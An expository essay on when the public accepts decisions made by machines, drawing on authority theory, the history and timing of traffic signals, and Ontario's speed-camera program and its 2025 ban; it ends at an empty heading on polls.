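# When the public accepts decisions made by machines, and what that implies for delegating to AI

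## What it means for the public to accept a machine's decision

A driver waits at a red light late at night, though the road is empty and nobody is watching. A week later, the same driver receives a speeding fine from a camera elsewhere and contests it. Both the light and the camera applied rules that people had written to prevent crashes.

Public authorities have given decisions to machines for about a century. Signals direct traffic, cameras trigger fines, stock exchanges halt trading automatically when prices move too far, and judges consult computed scores when they set bail or pass sentence. Some governments have now begun to hand tasks to artificial intelligence (AI). Psychologists and political scientists study when people tolerate such decisions and when they revolt, while philosophers study whether people ought to tolerate them. Writers often confuse these questions, partly because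 the two groups mean different things by "legitimacy".

### Belief and justification

*Authority* is the standing to give instructions that others treat as settling what to do, whether or not they agree. A road agency exercises authority through a red light, so a driver who thinks the wait is absurd still waits. A navigation app has no authority, because a driver who ignores its route isn't disobeying anyone.

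*Perceived legitimacy* is the belief of those affected that a decision-maker is entitled to decide. A survey can measure it, for instance by asking residents whether the city has the right to run speed cameras. *Justified authority* is authority that people have good reason to follow, whatever they believe about it. A signal at a blind crossing has justified authority even over a driver who regards all signals as a nuisance. The word "legitimate" can mislead because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) points out, theorists who follow the sociologist Max Weber often write "legitimate authority" where a political philosopher would see only a *de facto* authority, meaning one whose orders people generally obey because many of them think it has the right to give them.

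People can be mistaken about who has the right to rule. In *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) give the examples of Volkswagen, Wells Fargo and Enron, which all had good reputations until their misconduct came out. They think automated systems make such mistakes more likely because people stop re-examining an institution once it is part of daily life ("embeddedness"), computation looks objective, and many systems are proprietary, so outsiders cannot inspect them. They would therefore set the criteria for rightful power independently of public opinion and use opinion as a rough guide at best. They still think opinion is useful to campaigners, who can use it to put pressure on an operator that depends on public cooperation.

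*Acceptance* means complying with a decision and not trying to abolish the system that made it, because it seems rightful or at least tolerable, as a driver does at a red light. *Acquiescence* means complying only because resisting is difficult or expensive, or because nobody has noticed the system. A commuter who pays a camera fine because a hearing would cost a day's wages acquiesces, and so does a benefits claimant who doesn't know that software selected the file for review. The two can look identical until appealing becomes easier or a newspaper reveals the software, and people who had merely acquiesced begin to object.

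### Reasons to obey

The philosopher Robert Paul Wolff argued in 1970 that nobody should follow a directive they disagree with. In his view, each person has a duty to always act on their own moral judgment, and doing something because an authority said so violates that duty. The best-known reply is the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's *service conception*, which he set out in 1986 and revisited in *The Problem of Authority* (2006).

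Raz's conception of authority has three parts. First, an authority should base its directives on reasons that already apply to the people under it. Second, under what Raz called the normal justification thesis, it has authority over a person if that person would probably act better on those reasons by following its directives than by working things out alone. Third, when that condition holds, the directive replaces the person's own reasons for and against the act instead of being weighed alongside them.

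Two drivers approaching a crossing each have reason to avoid a collision and get across without much delay, but neither knows what the other will do. A signal assigns the turns, and both drivers do better by following it than by guessing. The signal also has to replace each driver's own judgment about whether to stop. If a driver weighed the red light against being late for work, others could not count on that driver stopping, and the arrangement would no longer help. Raz thought the ability to secure this kind of coordination was a major source of political legitimacy, perhaps the main one.

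The account fits some cases poorly, such as an empty junction with nobody to coordinate with, or a signal stuck on red. Critics ask how a person can know when to override a rule without doing the case-by-case thinking that the rule was meant to spare them. Raz answered that people should override the rule in clear cases, of which the stuck signal is one, and not go looking for the others.

Under the thesis, authority also varies by person and by subject. Software that predicts who will miss court could have authority over a magistrate who predicts badly but not over one who predicts well. Raz makes an exception where choosing for oneself matters more than choosing well. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a man should pick his own friends even if a team of government psychologists could steer him to better ones.

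The philosopher Thomas Christiano has a counterexample to the thesis that someone has authority over you if you do better by your own reasons when you obey them. George opposes the Nazis, who ask him to run a chemical weapons factory. He accepts because he is incompetent and will slow production more by taking their orders than by refusing. He does better by his own reasons if he obeys, so the thesis seems to give the Nazis authority over him, which can't be right. One repair, from Nathan Adams, adds that an authority must be trustworthy and must recognize the responsibility that comes with changing what other people have reason to do. A signal controller can't recognize that responsibility, so on this version the responsibility must lie with the agency that installed it.

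Raz's account also requires that people be able to form reliable beliefs about whether an authority is legitimate. Placani's *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* criticizes the account on the basis of this condition. The condition seems much easier to meet for some machines than for others. Anyone can watch the signal at a crossing for ten minutes and see whether it works, but a defendant whose judge relied on a proprietary score has no comparable way to check it.

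### What people respond to

Raz's test concerns the reasons people have, which may not be the reasons they act on. The standard work on why people obey is by the psychologist Tom Tyler. His *Why People Obey the Law* finds that people obey mainly because they believe in respecting legitimate authority, and much less because they fear punishment. His lecture *Legitimacy and Criminal Justice* calls deterrence costly and "minimally effective" at securing compliance. Tyler and Mentovich (2023), in *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, warn that threats can even weaken people's own commitment to the rules.

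Belief in legitimacy depends heavily on *procedural fairness*, which is how fair the decision process seems, whether or not the outcome is welcome. In *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023) divide the research findings into two components, the quality of decision-making (whether it is neutral, transparent and aimed at accuracy) and the treatment of people with dignity and respect. People may read both as signs of their standing in the group. Engel (2026) makes one of the strongest claims in *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, writing that for almost any legal rule, the most important source of compliance is how a person felt when officials or courts dealt with them or someone close to them.

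A sense of fair treatment predicts compliance but may not be its only cause. Fair procedures also produce more accurate outcomes, and part of their effect on legitimacy seems to come from that accuracy.

A machine can do well on one of the two components and badly on the other. A camera can't sneer at a driver or let a friend off, but it also can't listen to an explanation. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach note that people might see an algorithm as free of personal bias or as discriminatory, and that they may not feel treated with dignity when a program processes them as data points. This probably explains some of the opening contrast. The red light delayed the driver by half a minute, accused nobody, and would have stopped anyone. The fine singled out and accused one person, and at that point *contestability*, the practical ability of an affected person to challenge a decision and have it changed,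 starts to matter.

The political scientist Fritz Scharpf, writing about the European Union, separated *input legitimacy*, which depends on who had a say, from *output legitimacy*, which depends on results. Schmidt's *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* added *throughput legitimacy*, which concerns the process in between and is judged by criteria such as accountability, transparency and openness to consultation. For a speed camera, input is whether residents or their council chose to have it. Throughput covers where the city puts it, how much speeding it tolerates, who checks the photographs and how appeals work. Output is whether people slow down and fewer get hurt. A resident can easily approve of one of these while strongly objecting to another.

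Engel and two colleagues ran a laboratory experiment on how much people care about having a say for its own sake. Participants earned money at a tedious task and owed 30% of it in tax, which went to charitable causes on a list of ten. By default, the recipient was chosen at random. Participants could pay to switch to a system that gave them some influence. In one version the majority's choice received all the money, in another the three most popular causes shared it, and in a third each cause received a share in proportion to its votes. The more influence a system offered, the more participants were willing to pay for it and the more faithfully they paid their tax.

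Most participants correctly expected other people to vote for recipients that they also found acceptable themselves, and the researchers concluded that participants mostly wanted the vote to influence where the money went, rather than for the sake of taking part. This was one experiment, largely on students. If the result generalizes, people will not much mind lacking a vote on a machine while it does what they would have voted for, but they will ask for one when it stops doing so.

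Good results don't automatically earn credit, however. Engel stresses that the public may simply not notice when government performs well, or badly.

### Three kinds of machine, and who decides

The phrase "machine decision" covers several quite different kinds of *delegation*, which means giving a person or machine the power to decide within set limits while keeping the ability to take that power back.

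A *fixed-rule system*, such as a traffic signal timer or an automatic trading halt, applies a rule that people wrote and can state in advance. The people who chose the numbers in the rule make the decision. For example, someone at the road agency chose forty seconds of red for everyone before knowing whom it would delay. A speed camera is mostly a fixed-rule system too, even where a clerk checks the photograph before the fine goes out.

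Other machines make predictions that a human considers when deciding. The standard case is the *risk score*, a number computed from data on past cases that estimates how likely a person is to be rearrested or to miss a court date. Formally, the score only informs the judge, as a doctor's diagnosis informs a patient, and the judge makes the decision. In practice, how much the judge decides depends on how often the judge departs from the score. In designing their study, Hermstrüwer and Langenbach distinguished an official who treats the software's assessment as additional information from one who usually follows it. The second official has in effect delegated most of the decisions to the machine, despite still signing them.

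The company that built the score also shares in the decision. It may have chosen the past data, the outcome to predict and the point at which "high risk" begins. Stone and Mittelstadt argue that such outside experts make real policy choices without going through any process that entitles them to, which creates a new relation of power that needs its own justification. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich disagrees. He holds that AI creates no separate need for justification when the system that uses it was already coercive.

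The remaining kind of machine exercises judgment. An agency gives it a general standard and a particular case, and nobody has stated the answer in advance. For example, a language model might rule on whether a late applicant had a reasonable excuse. The model decides in the ordinary sense of the word, although the agency sets the limits and can withdraw the power, and the developer has shaped the model's tendencies in training.

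In 2025, Engel and two other colleagues tested how strong those leanings are by giving four language models three dilemmas in which sacrificing one person saves five. In the mildest, where an observer pulls a lever to divert a trolley, all four models were more willing to intervene than human participants. In the other two, Claude was very hesitant, while the other three sacrificed the one person quite readily. The researchers then told the models which moral theory to follow. Gemini complied, Mistral shifted somewhat, Llama hardly moved, and Claude resisted the utilitarian instruction. Those models are now old and the dilemmas artificial, but instructions and training probably both shape the decisions of newer models in real cases too. An agency that writes instructions for such a model shares the decision with the model's developer, and can learn how much each controls only by testing.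 A human official's mind is no easier to inspect, as Engel concedes, but people have had thousands of years of practice at dealing with one another.

### Measuring acceptance

Compliance rates are easy to collect but reveal little about why people comply. Drivers may stop at a traffic signal because they respect it or because they fear a fine, and the compliance rate can be the same either way. David Hume raised a similar problem with the argument that people consent to a government by staying in its country. He argued that a man who has been carried onto a ship, and can leave only by jumping into a stormy sea, does not consent to the captain's authority by staying aboard. The philosopher A. John Simmons later listed conditions for silence or inaction to count as consent: everyone must understand that it counts, it must be clear how and when to consent, consenting must not be hard, and the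 consequences of refusing must not be too severe. Driving past a traffic camera on the only road to work fails the first condition and probably the last.

Wenzelburger, König and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms in the public sector. Why context matters*, surveyed 2,661 people in Germany about software that predicts burglaries and software that detects skin cancer, and randomly varied how well the software performed. Performance affected acceptance much less than how important respondents thought the problem was and how far they trusted the organization running the software. A poll about a policing algorithm therefore measures, to a considerable extent, what people think of the police. The researchers also observe that citizens often deal with algorithms without knowing it, and often cannot opt out when the state uses them. Many respondents are therefore giving an opinion on something they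 have never knowingly encountered.

A referendum is harder to dismiss than a poll because its result has consequences. But it reduces many concerns to one question on one day. People voting on cameras that issue fines may be moved by safety, privacy or suspicion about where the money goes, and the result doesn't show which. It also combines the votes of people who never expect a fine with those of people who have just had one.

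Vandalism shows that somebody feels strongly, but it takes very few people, and a year with little of it may only mean that the machines are better protected. Lawsuits require money and legal grounds, so people tend to sue over something the law covers, such as a defective notice or an improper contract, when their real grievance may be the machine itself. The number of challenges is also ambiguous, since a rise may mean that resentment is growing or that appealing has become easier. A low number is decent evidence of acceptance only where people know about the system and can afford to challenge it.

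Officials or judges usually decide to withdraw a system, and they have reasons of their own, so a withdrawal doesn't necessarily show that the public rejected it. A council may drop a system because the contract got expensive or a court found a flaw in the statute, even if most residents like it. It may also keep an unpopular one for years if the people it harms don't vote or have never found out that a machine was involved.

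## Traffic signals: how a timer replaced the police officer

People probably obey red lights more often than any other decision made by a machine. With the first traffic signals, however, a police officer chose who should go, and the lamps made that choice visible from further away. The first timer that could replace the officer came more than fifty years after the first signal.

### From the gas lamp to the timer

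The first signal went up outside Parliament in London in December 1868. John Peake Knight, a railway superintendent, borrowed the design from the railways. It was a tall post with arms that a constable raised to stop traffic, and red and green gas lamps for after dark. It was meant to spare constables from standing among the carriages. The Home Secretary told MPs in March 1869, according to Hansard, the record of debates in Parliament, that a policeman had died of injuries received at one of the crossings there and that vehicles had knocked down two members.

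In early January 1869, gas leaked into the signal's hollow post and exploded when a constable opened its door, burning his face. Smithsonian Magazine's *Chaotic Traffic From Horse-Drawn Carriages Inspired the World's First Traffic Lights* says the government gave up at that point, but the signal was still working in March. The Home Secretary said then that omnibus and cab drivers, who knew the signal, obeyed it, and that other drivers were starting to. Engelsberg Ideas' *How the traffic light changed the world* gives a less favourable account, in which many drivers ignored the signal or misread the half-lowered arms that meant "caution", and it kept breaking down. By 1871 it stood unlit, and workers removed it the following year. Its troubles seem to have come from unreliability and unfamiliarity, not from a dislike of taking orders from a signal, which a constable operated anyway.

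The electric signal that James Hoge designed for Cleveland in 1914 also kept the officer, but moved him to a booth on the sidewalk, where he operated it with a switch. Smithsonian Magazine's *A Brief History of the Stoplight* (2018) quotes the city's public safety director saying a year later that the public was pleased. He was not a neutral witness, and the earlier method was easy to improve on, since drivers had paid little attention to the officers who stood in the road blowing whistles. An officer in a booth could still use judgment. In one early system, described in American City & County's *In our century*, he sounded an alarm when there was a fire and walked into the street to clear a path for the engines.

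In 1920 William Potts, a Detroit policeman who had studied electrical engineering, added the yellow light to the traffic signal. A person operating a signal by hand can see that a car is too close to stop and briefly hold the cross traffic. The yellow light gave drivers some of that time through a fixed rule. An officer still operated New York's first permanent signals, also from 1920, from a tower, and someone used a manual switch to control the signals at six junctions that Salt Lake City linked in 1917.

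Automatic timers arrived in 1922 and took over the decisions of the officer at the junction. By the late 1920s, most American cities had pre-timed systems, according to the Library of Congress' *Taking On Traffic* (2018). The officials who set the timers now decided how long traffic would wait. Shorpy's *Left on White* reproduces *Washington Post* reports from 1925 and 1926 that describe how officials did this in Washington. Their plan gave Sixteenth Street one minute of green and the cross streets 25 or 30 seconds. Shortly before the system opened, officials arranged to drive up and down the street at three in the morning to work out how long each direction should run. Under the Cleveland-style system, an officer had cleared the street when he saw a fire engine. Washington's officials wrote a rule that a fire alarm would turn every light red for four minutes.

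The next signals responded to drivers. In February 1928 Baltimore tried a signal by the inventor Charles Adler that stayed green for the main road until a driver on the side street honked. Telephone transmitters inside two funnels picked up the noise and started the motor that changed the lights. Metal plates in the road soon replaced the horn, since they detected a car without any action by the driver. *Traffic Control* (Papers Past), a 1929 newspaper report from Chicago, called a signal of this kind a "robot".

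Engineers call this vehicle-actuated control, and it leaves less to the machine than the word "robot" suggests. According to the US Federal Highway Administration's *Traffic Signal Timing Manual*, a green light lasts for a set minimum, and each car that then crosses the detector extends it a little. The green ends when the gap between cars gets too long, or when it reaches a set maximum while somebody else is waiting. The maximum also protects other road users if a broken detector keeps reporting cars. People choose all of these limits, and traffic determines only when each green ends within them.

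### What drivers, police and pedestrians said

Drivers mostly complained about confusion. On Fifth Avenue in New York in the early 1920s, green meant that the side streets could go and Fifth Avenue had to stop. When Washington switched on its lights in January 1926, left turns caused tie-ups along the street, though police took no signal violations to traffic court that night. In an Irish neighborhood of Syracuse, residents objected to the British red above the Irish green and, according to Washington State Magazine, vandalized the signals frequently until the city put green on top. They objected to what the colors stood for, so reversing the lamps satisfied them even though a machine still directed traffic.

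A subtler complaint was that drivers had begun to stare at the lamp and ignore each other. The Detroit Automobile Club held a "Courtesy Week" as early as 1916. By 1930, a Michigan policeman said drivers were becoming more critical and would not put up with waiting at red lights.

Police forces had reason to like the timer. After a tour in 1925, Washington's traffic director reported that new signals in Detroit would free 150 officers from street corners for other traffic duty. But the police also lost control of how streets ran. *Controlling walking in Stockholm during the inter-war period* (Emanuel, 2019) summarizes how American engineers gradually displaced police officers as the leading profession in traffic, and how the aim shifted from keeping order to moving vehicles efficiently.

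Pedestrians lost the most. In *When Cities Treated Cars as Dangerous Intruders*, the historian Peter Norton describes a public that thought the street belonged to everyone on foot. Women in Kansas City hit policemen with parasols for trying to keep them out of the roadway, and in 1921 an Illinois judge struck down a Joliet rule requiring people to cross at right angles or on crosswalks. Norton argues that organized motoring interests overturned this view by 1930 through campaigns about law, manners and engineering. Signals were introduced during the same years, so some of what now looks like natural respect for the red light comes from pedestrians' defeat in that political fight.

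In Stockholm the fight lasted longer. Officials blamed bad manners for pedestrians crossing on red, but pedestrians who wrote to newspapers said that red was safer, because on green they had to watch for turning cars. Emanuel accepts their explanation. A newspaper that tested one signal in 1935 found that the yellow, when pedestrians could expect traffic from both directions to be stationary, lasted at most a second and a half. The traffic inspector replied that the automatic signals always gave at least three seconds. But officers could also work the signals by hand, and some gave pedestrians less time than the timer did, so the police considered posting a notice at the controls.

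### How a fixed-time signal decides

A fixed-time signal repeats a cycle, and an engineer must choose how long the cycle lasts and how to divide it. The usual starting point is a formula that the British researcher F. V. Webster published in 1958, which, as University of Idaho's *Cycle Length Determination* explains, gives the cycle that minimizes delay at the junction:

C = (1.5L + 5) / (1 − Y)

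C is the cycle length in seconds. L is the number of seconds lost per cycle while one stream clears the junction and the next gets moving. Y measures how busy the junction is. For each green period, the engineer takes the most heavily loaded approach and divides the vehicles' arrival rate by the rate at which they could get through if the light stayed green. Y is the sum of these ratios.

Suppose 720 vehicles an hour arrive on a main road and 360 on a side street, and each road could pass 1,800 an hour if its light were always green. The ratios are 0.4 and 0.2, so Y is 0.6. If L is 8 seconds, the formula gives 17 divided by 0.4, or a cycle of 42.5 seconds. The Idaho guide recommends rounding up to a multiple of five, which makes the cycle 45 seconds. Subtracting the lost time leaves 37 seconds of green, and dividing them two to one gives the main road about 25 seconds and the side street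 about 12.

Both shorter and longer cycles would do worse. This traffic needs green for 60% of the time, so C − 8 must be at least 0.6C, which makes the shortest possible cycle 20 seconds. A 20-second cycle would work only if cars arrived perfectly evenly, because it has no spare green time to clear the queue left by a chance bunch. A very long cycle loses less time to signal changes but holds people at red while the other road's green is only partly used.

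The formula breaks down as Y approaches 1. At 0.9 it gives 170 seconds, and at 1 it gives no answer, because the traffic would need green all the time, leaving no time for the signal to change. FHWA's *Signal Timing Under Saturated Conditions* advises engineers to stop minimizing delay once queues grow from one cycle to the next, and instead to try to get as many cars through as possible. If that fails, they should choose where the queue will do the least damage.

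This arithmetic depends on someone's decision about whose delay counts, and Y includes only vehicles. In the example, a pedestrian has to cross the main road during the side street's 12 seconds, which is enough time to cover 12 metres at one metre per second. The Conversation's *How traffic signals favour cars and discourage walking* argues that many signals make pedestrians press a button because giving them enough time to cross in every cycle would delay cars. It estimates that people on foot spend about a fifth of their time waiting at junctions. The FHWA report on saturated junctions includes longer pedestrian crossing times in a list of obstacles headed "Demons".

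### Why drivers obey

A traffic signal helps drivers coordinate, as in Raz's account of authority, and is largely self-enforcing. Once other drivers follow the lights, anyone who runs a red drives into the path of people who have a green and don't expect them, so even a selfish driver who doesn't care about the law has a reason to stop.

Stopping also takes little time. In the 45-second cycle above, a driver who arrives at a random moment and meets no queue waits on average about five seconds on the main road and twelve on the side street. The driver of an expensive car waits as long as anyone else in the same lane. Drivers can also see right away what their wait is for, because the cross traffic starts moving, and a minute later the roles reverse. People burdened by other public decisions can rarely see what the burden was for, let alone so quickly.

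If this explanation is right, people should obey signals less when disobeying is safer or the signal serves them worse. The measured rates mostly fit this prediction. *Analysis of Traffic Crashes Caused by Motorcyclists Running Red Lights in Guangdong* cites a study in Changsha, China, in which 0.14% of motorists ran red lights, compared with between 18% and 19% of pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, who can slip through gaps that a car can't. In *Behaviour of motorcyclists and bicyclists before and after a road safety campaign*, also from Changsha, the rate for riders was 45.1% in 2019 and still 41.5% in 2021, after a national campaign. Such large differences between studies of one city suggest that the results depend heavily on the choice of junctions and the method of counting. Pedestrians also comply more in some places. At seven Vancouver junctions with many pedestrian injuries,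 *Pedestrian Injury and Human Behaviour* found that only 3.2% of 9,808 people stepped out against the steady hand signal, though another 9.8% did so while it was flashing.

Fear of the police doesn't obviously explain why drivers run so few red lights. *Common Traffic Violations of Bus Drivers in Urban China* found that bus drivers ran 2.2% of lights with no officer present and 2.9% with one. This is weak evidence, because the difference was not statistically significant and the study had only 172 observations with police present.

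American figures usually count violations per hour. Hu's *Red light running* cites an analysis of 19 junctions in four states that found 3.2 violations an hour at each, which would be about one vehicle in 300 at a junction carrying 1,000 an hour. In a 2023 survey, 81% of drivers said it was very or extremely dangerous to run a light that had just turned red when they could have stopped, and 27% admitted doing it in the past month. Engineers cause some violations by timing the lights badly. Lengthening the yellow by about a second in Philadelphia cut violations by 36%. Crashes involving red-light running killed 1,086 people in the United States in 2023.

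### When the signal fails or goes away

When a traffic signal is dead, Britain's Highway Code tells drivers to treat the junction as unmarked and proceed with great care, and many American states require everyone to stop first, as at a four-way stop sign. Engineers have also planned for worse faults, such as conflicting directions having a green at the same time. A separate monitor in the control cabinet checks for this and, if it happens, switches the signal to flashing, leaving drivers to decide among themselves who goes first.

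Signals can also fail less visibly, when a sensor misses someone. Norton complained to the University of Virginia (2006) that the sensors behind left-turn signals detect cars but not bicycles. Several American states now let cyclists and motorcyclists who have waited long enough proceed carefully through a red light.

Some towns have removed working signals. In September 2009, Portishead in the west of England switched off the lights at a busy junction for a four-week trial and then left them off. Martin Cassini reported that journey times fell by more than half with no loss of safety for pedestrians, but he had campaigned for the trial, and four weeks at one junction is far too short to measure injuries. There is better evidence from Philadelphia, which replaced signals with stop signs at 199 quiet junctions. Bhagwant Persaud and colleagues estimated in 1997 that crashes fell by about 24%.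 The Dutch town of Drachten also removed the lights from its main square, but it rebuilt the square around a roundabout at the same time, so the effect of removing the lights is hard to separate.

These cases suggest that drivers can often coordinate by sight when traffic is light or slow, and that some signals were never needed. The Ohio highway department complained early on that villages put up signals out of vanity. But blind pedestrians can't coordinate by sight, and they may need the signal more than anyone else at the junction. Organizations for blind people have objected strongly to street designs that depend on eye contact.

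### The empty junction at night

The philosopher M.B.E. Smith used examples of this kind in *Is There a Prima Facie Obligation to Obey the Law?* (1973). A prima facie obligation is one that binds unless something outweighs it. Smith argued that if the obligation to obey the law were serious, breaking the law would be seriously wrong even when the act had nothing else wrong with it. A driver who goes through a red light at two in the morning, with a clear view and nobody near, has broken the law and done nothing else wrong, and hardly anyone would call the act seriously wrong. Smith concluded that the law as such creates at most a trivial obligation, and that the serious reasons for obeying it come from elsewhere, such as the danger of hitting someone.

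Smith thought fairness could not support a general duty to obey the law, because many breaches deprive nobody of anything. One might call the driver unfair to everyone who does wait, but the people who stopped at that light earlier in the day are no worse off.

Another reply is that the driver may be wrong about the road being empty. This changes the example, since Smith can stipulate that the road is empty, but real drivers can't. Hu reports that the red-light runners in fatal crashes were more likely than the other drivers involved to be speeding or drunk, so the people who rely on their own judgment at night include some of the worst judges. The legal theorists Larry Alexander and Frederick Schauer argued that an authority can have good reason to demand that everyone stop every time, because exceptions lead to mistakes, even though a particular driver on a particular night has no good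 reason to comply. Neither is being irrational, and rewording the rule would not remove the conflict.

William Edmundson's *Three Anarchical Fallacies* (1998) argues that even if people have no general duty to obey a legitimate state's laws, they can have a duty to the state not to resist its officials when they apply the law to a particular person. A driver who may have done nothing wrong by running a red light would still do wrong by refusing to pull over for the officer who saw it.

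Smith seems to be right about the driver who really can see that the road is empty. The light has no authority over that driver on that occasion, though the agency still has reason to want it obeyed. But the timer makes this situation much more common. The officer in the Cleveland booth would have seen a lone car coming and flipped the switch. A vehicle-actuated signal can do nearly the same by skipping the green for a road where nobody is waiting, so engineers can remove much of the problem by installing a detector.

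### Signals that retime themselves

Computers took over signal timing long before today's AI. *Chicago's Computerized Traffic Control System* (1979) describes a minicomputer running 73 junctions in place of a fixed-time system from 1926. The new system had up to 15 stored timing patterns and seven vehicle-actuated modes, and a human operator helped choose among them. Newer adaptive systems make more of these adjustments themselves. *A real jam*, from the Illinois Center for Transportation, reports a trial on Neil Street in Illinois of signals that monitor traffic along the road and adjust their timing to it. Google's Green Light uses Google Maps traffic data to recommend better timings to cities including Seattle, Hamburg, Manchester and Rio de Janeiro, whose engineers decide whether to adopt them.

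Drivers have little chance of noticing whether an engineer using Webster's formula or a learning system set a signal's timing, because the lamps look the same. A driver who waits ten seconds longer than last week can't tell whether new software or heavier traffic is the cause. LibreTexts' *Traffic Signals* says signals are generally well accepted but badly configured ones irritate drivers, which suggests that people respond to the wait rather than to how it was calculated. Their compliance is therefore poor evidence that they accept AI setting the timing.

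Adaptive timing also makes the signal harder to check. A resident with a stopwatch can work out a fixed cycle in a few minutes and complain to the council that the side street gets only 12 seconds. When the timing changes between cycles, the resident can still see that the lights never send two streams of traffic into each other, but can't tell whether the software keeps favoring the main road. It could well do so without anyone intending it, because a system that counts cars but not pedestrians will set the green times to suit cars.

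## Speed cameras in Ontario: effective, supported in polls and banned

Speed limits need outside enforcement far more than traffic signals do, because a driver who runs a red light may hit another car, while one who does 50 km/h past a school where the limit is 40 usually just arrives sooner. Between 2020 and 2025, cities in Ontario, Canada, used cameras to enforce speed limits. Speeding fell at about four in five of the Toronto sites that researchers could compare, and most drivers told pollsters that they supported cameras near schools. But the provincial government banned speed cameras from 14 November 2025.

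### How the fine worked

Toronto put its cameras in Community Safety Zones, stretches of road the city had designated for extra protection, nearly all of them near schools. Staff ranked possible sites by past collisions, measured speeds, traffic volume and the share of pupils living within walking distance. Warning signs went up at least 90 days before the first fine.

The City of Toronto's *Automated Speed Enforcement* describes the process behind a camera fine. A device measured the speed of passing vehicles, and a camera photographed those above the limit. A provincial offences officer authorised by the province to issue these penalties then reviewed the images and looked up the licence plate. The registered owner received the notice regardless of who had been driving. The Region of Waterloo's *Administrative Penalties Program* explains that the camera identifies the plate, not the driver.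 A camera fine added no demerit points to the driver's record, unlike a speeding ticket from a police officer.

The penalty rose with the speed and included a surcharge for victims of crime and a fee for the plate search. The owner had 30 days to pay or dispute it. From January 2025, disputes in Toronto went through an administrative system instead of the courts. A screening officer reviewed the case first, and an owner who disagreed with the decision could take it to a hearing officer. Missing an in-person screening carried a $60 fee, according to the City of Toronto's *Automated Speed Enforcement Fees*, and an owner who ignored the notice could eventually be denied a licence plate.

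### Weeks without a warning

The province allowed 23 days after an offence for the notice to be issued, and the notice then had to travel by post. Someone who sped past the same camera every working morning could collect more than a dozen fines before learning of the first, whereas a police officer who pulls a car over tells the driver immediately.

In June 2025 Toronto's council asked staff whether the city could cap the number of fines an owner received from one camera before the first notice arrived. The City of Toronto's *Feasibility of Limiting the Number of Automated Speed Enforcement Infractions* (2025) gave the staff's reply. Of the 94,243 infractions in the first month of enforcement at all the current sites, about 5,800 went to repeat offenders, which staff called a very low proportion. They warned that a cap would weaken deterrence and make Toronto inconsistent with other cities.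 The city's lawyers added that a cap might in effect exempt a driver from provincial law at the camera's location for a few days, which a city has no power to do.

Signs warned drivers about the speed cameras, so those who saw them had a reason to slow down: they could be fined each time they sped past. But drivers who missed the signs could be caught several more times before the first fine arrived, and until then the fines couldn't deter them.

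By October, with a ban expected, the city had changed its approach. Under the City of Toronto's *Automated Speed Enforcement Program Update* (2025), an owner would not get a second fine from the same camera until at least seven days after the first was issued. Staff also planned to put up bigger signs and test running the cameras only from 7 a.m. to 9 p.m. on weekdays. The changes were due by 15 November, one day after the ban took effect. In February 2026, staff told councillors that the question of a cap was moot.

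### What the cameras did to speeds

The main evidence comes from researchers at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children (SickKids) and Toronto Metropolitan University. They studied 250 school zones between July 2020 and December 2022, while the city rotated 50 mobile cameras among them. SickKids' *Automated Speed Enforcement Program Evaluation* (2023) sets out the method, and the journal *Injury Prevention* published the study in 2025.

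The study was quasi-experimental because the researchers compared speeds with and without cameras, but nobody assigned the cameras to sites at random. At 204 of the sites, the city had measured speeds before the cameras were installed, using rubber tubes laid across the road for two or three weekdays. Once installed, the cameras recorded speeds themselves. The city also laid tubes beside 23 working cameras and found that the two methods agreed. To check whether drivers were slowing down everywhere, the researchers also had measurements from 44 sites still waiting for a camera.

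The share of vehicles speeding was an estimated 45% lower in relative terms with a camera (margin of error 39% to 49%), after adjusting for road type, speed limit, season and part of the city. The share dropped from 52% to 29% on 40 km/h streets and from 57% to 43% on 30 km/h streets, so many drivers still sped in front of the camera. The fall was largest among the fastest drivers, with the number of vehicles more than 20 km/h over the limit down 88%, according to SickKids' *Automated speed enforcement significantly reduces speeding in Toronto school zones*.

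Speeding was clearly more common at the waiting sites than at sites with cameras, which supports the result. The 85th percentile speed, which 85% of vehicles stay at or below, gave weaker support because it did not differ significantly between camera sites and waiting sites. Some of those groups contained only six or eight sites. Sites were also chosen partly for their recorded speeds, so some of the drop may have happened without cameras, since an unusually high reading tends to be followed by a lower one. The pandemic also closed schools and reduced traffic for part of the study.

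None of this could easily produce a fall as large as 45%. It is much less certain that the cameras prevented injuries in Toronto, because collisions with pedestrians near them were too rare for the researchers to tell. The evidence that cameras reduce injuries comes from research elsewhere, including a review of 14 observational studies in which injuries near cameras fell by 12% to 65%.

### From authorisation to ban

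Ontario's premier, Doug Ford, banned speed cameras that his own government had allowed. A Liberal government had passed the enabling law in 2017, but cities could not issue fines until Ford's Progressive Conservatives adopted the regulations in December 2019. One of his ministers said through a spokesperson that the policy was "about protecting vulnerable road users", Global News' *The Ford government legalized speed cameras in 2019* (2025) reports. By September 2025 Ford was calling the cameras "nothing but a tax grab".

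Toronto had meanwhile gone from 50 cameras to 75 in 2023 and 150 in early 2025. Marshall's *One more sign should do it…* (2026) reports that they issued 628,165 tickets between January 2025 and the ban, while the police unit that enforces traffic law for the city's road-safety plan wrote about 14,500 in the year. Other cities expanded quickly too. Narcity's *A new Ontario driving study* reports that Vaughan, north of Toronto, suspended its new program in June 2025 after issuing more than 32,000 tickets in three weeks. The number of people with a personal grievance was growing fast. In a survey that spring, 23% of Ontario drivers said they had received a camera ticket, up from 17% a year earlier.

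A camera on Parkside Drive, a fast road beside a large Toronto park, became the best-known target of vandalism. It issued more than 70,000 tickets worth $7.5 million, and vandals cut it down several times (Choghri, 2026, *Toronto streets 'significantly' more dangerous one year after speed camera ban*). In September 2025, vandals cut down 16 cameras across the city.

The dispute over revenue was sharpest in Toronto, which spent the fines on road safety. On the day the ban took effect, Mayor Olivia Chow said the fines had helped pay for over 900 crossing guards and 18 police officers. The transport minister, Prabmeet Sarkaria, told CTV News that fines should not be paying for essential workers and that the arrangement showed the city had been using the cameras as a "cash grab". The province offered cities $210 million for speed bumps, raised crosswalks, signs and other measures.

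Ford had also said he didn't believe the cameras slowed drivers down. Ontario's association of police chiefs disagreed and urged him to keep them. The research the government had considered is still unknown because changes to the province's transparency law blocked the release of its speed camera studies, according to Global News' *Transparency law changes block release of Ford government speed cameras studies* (2026).

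### What the polls found

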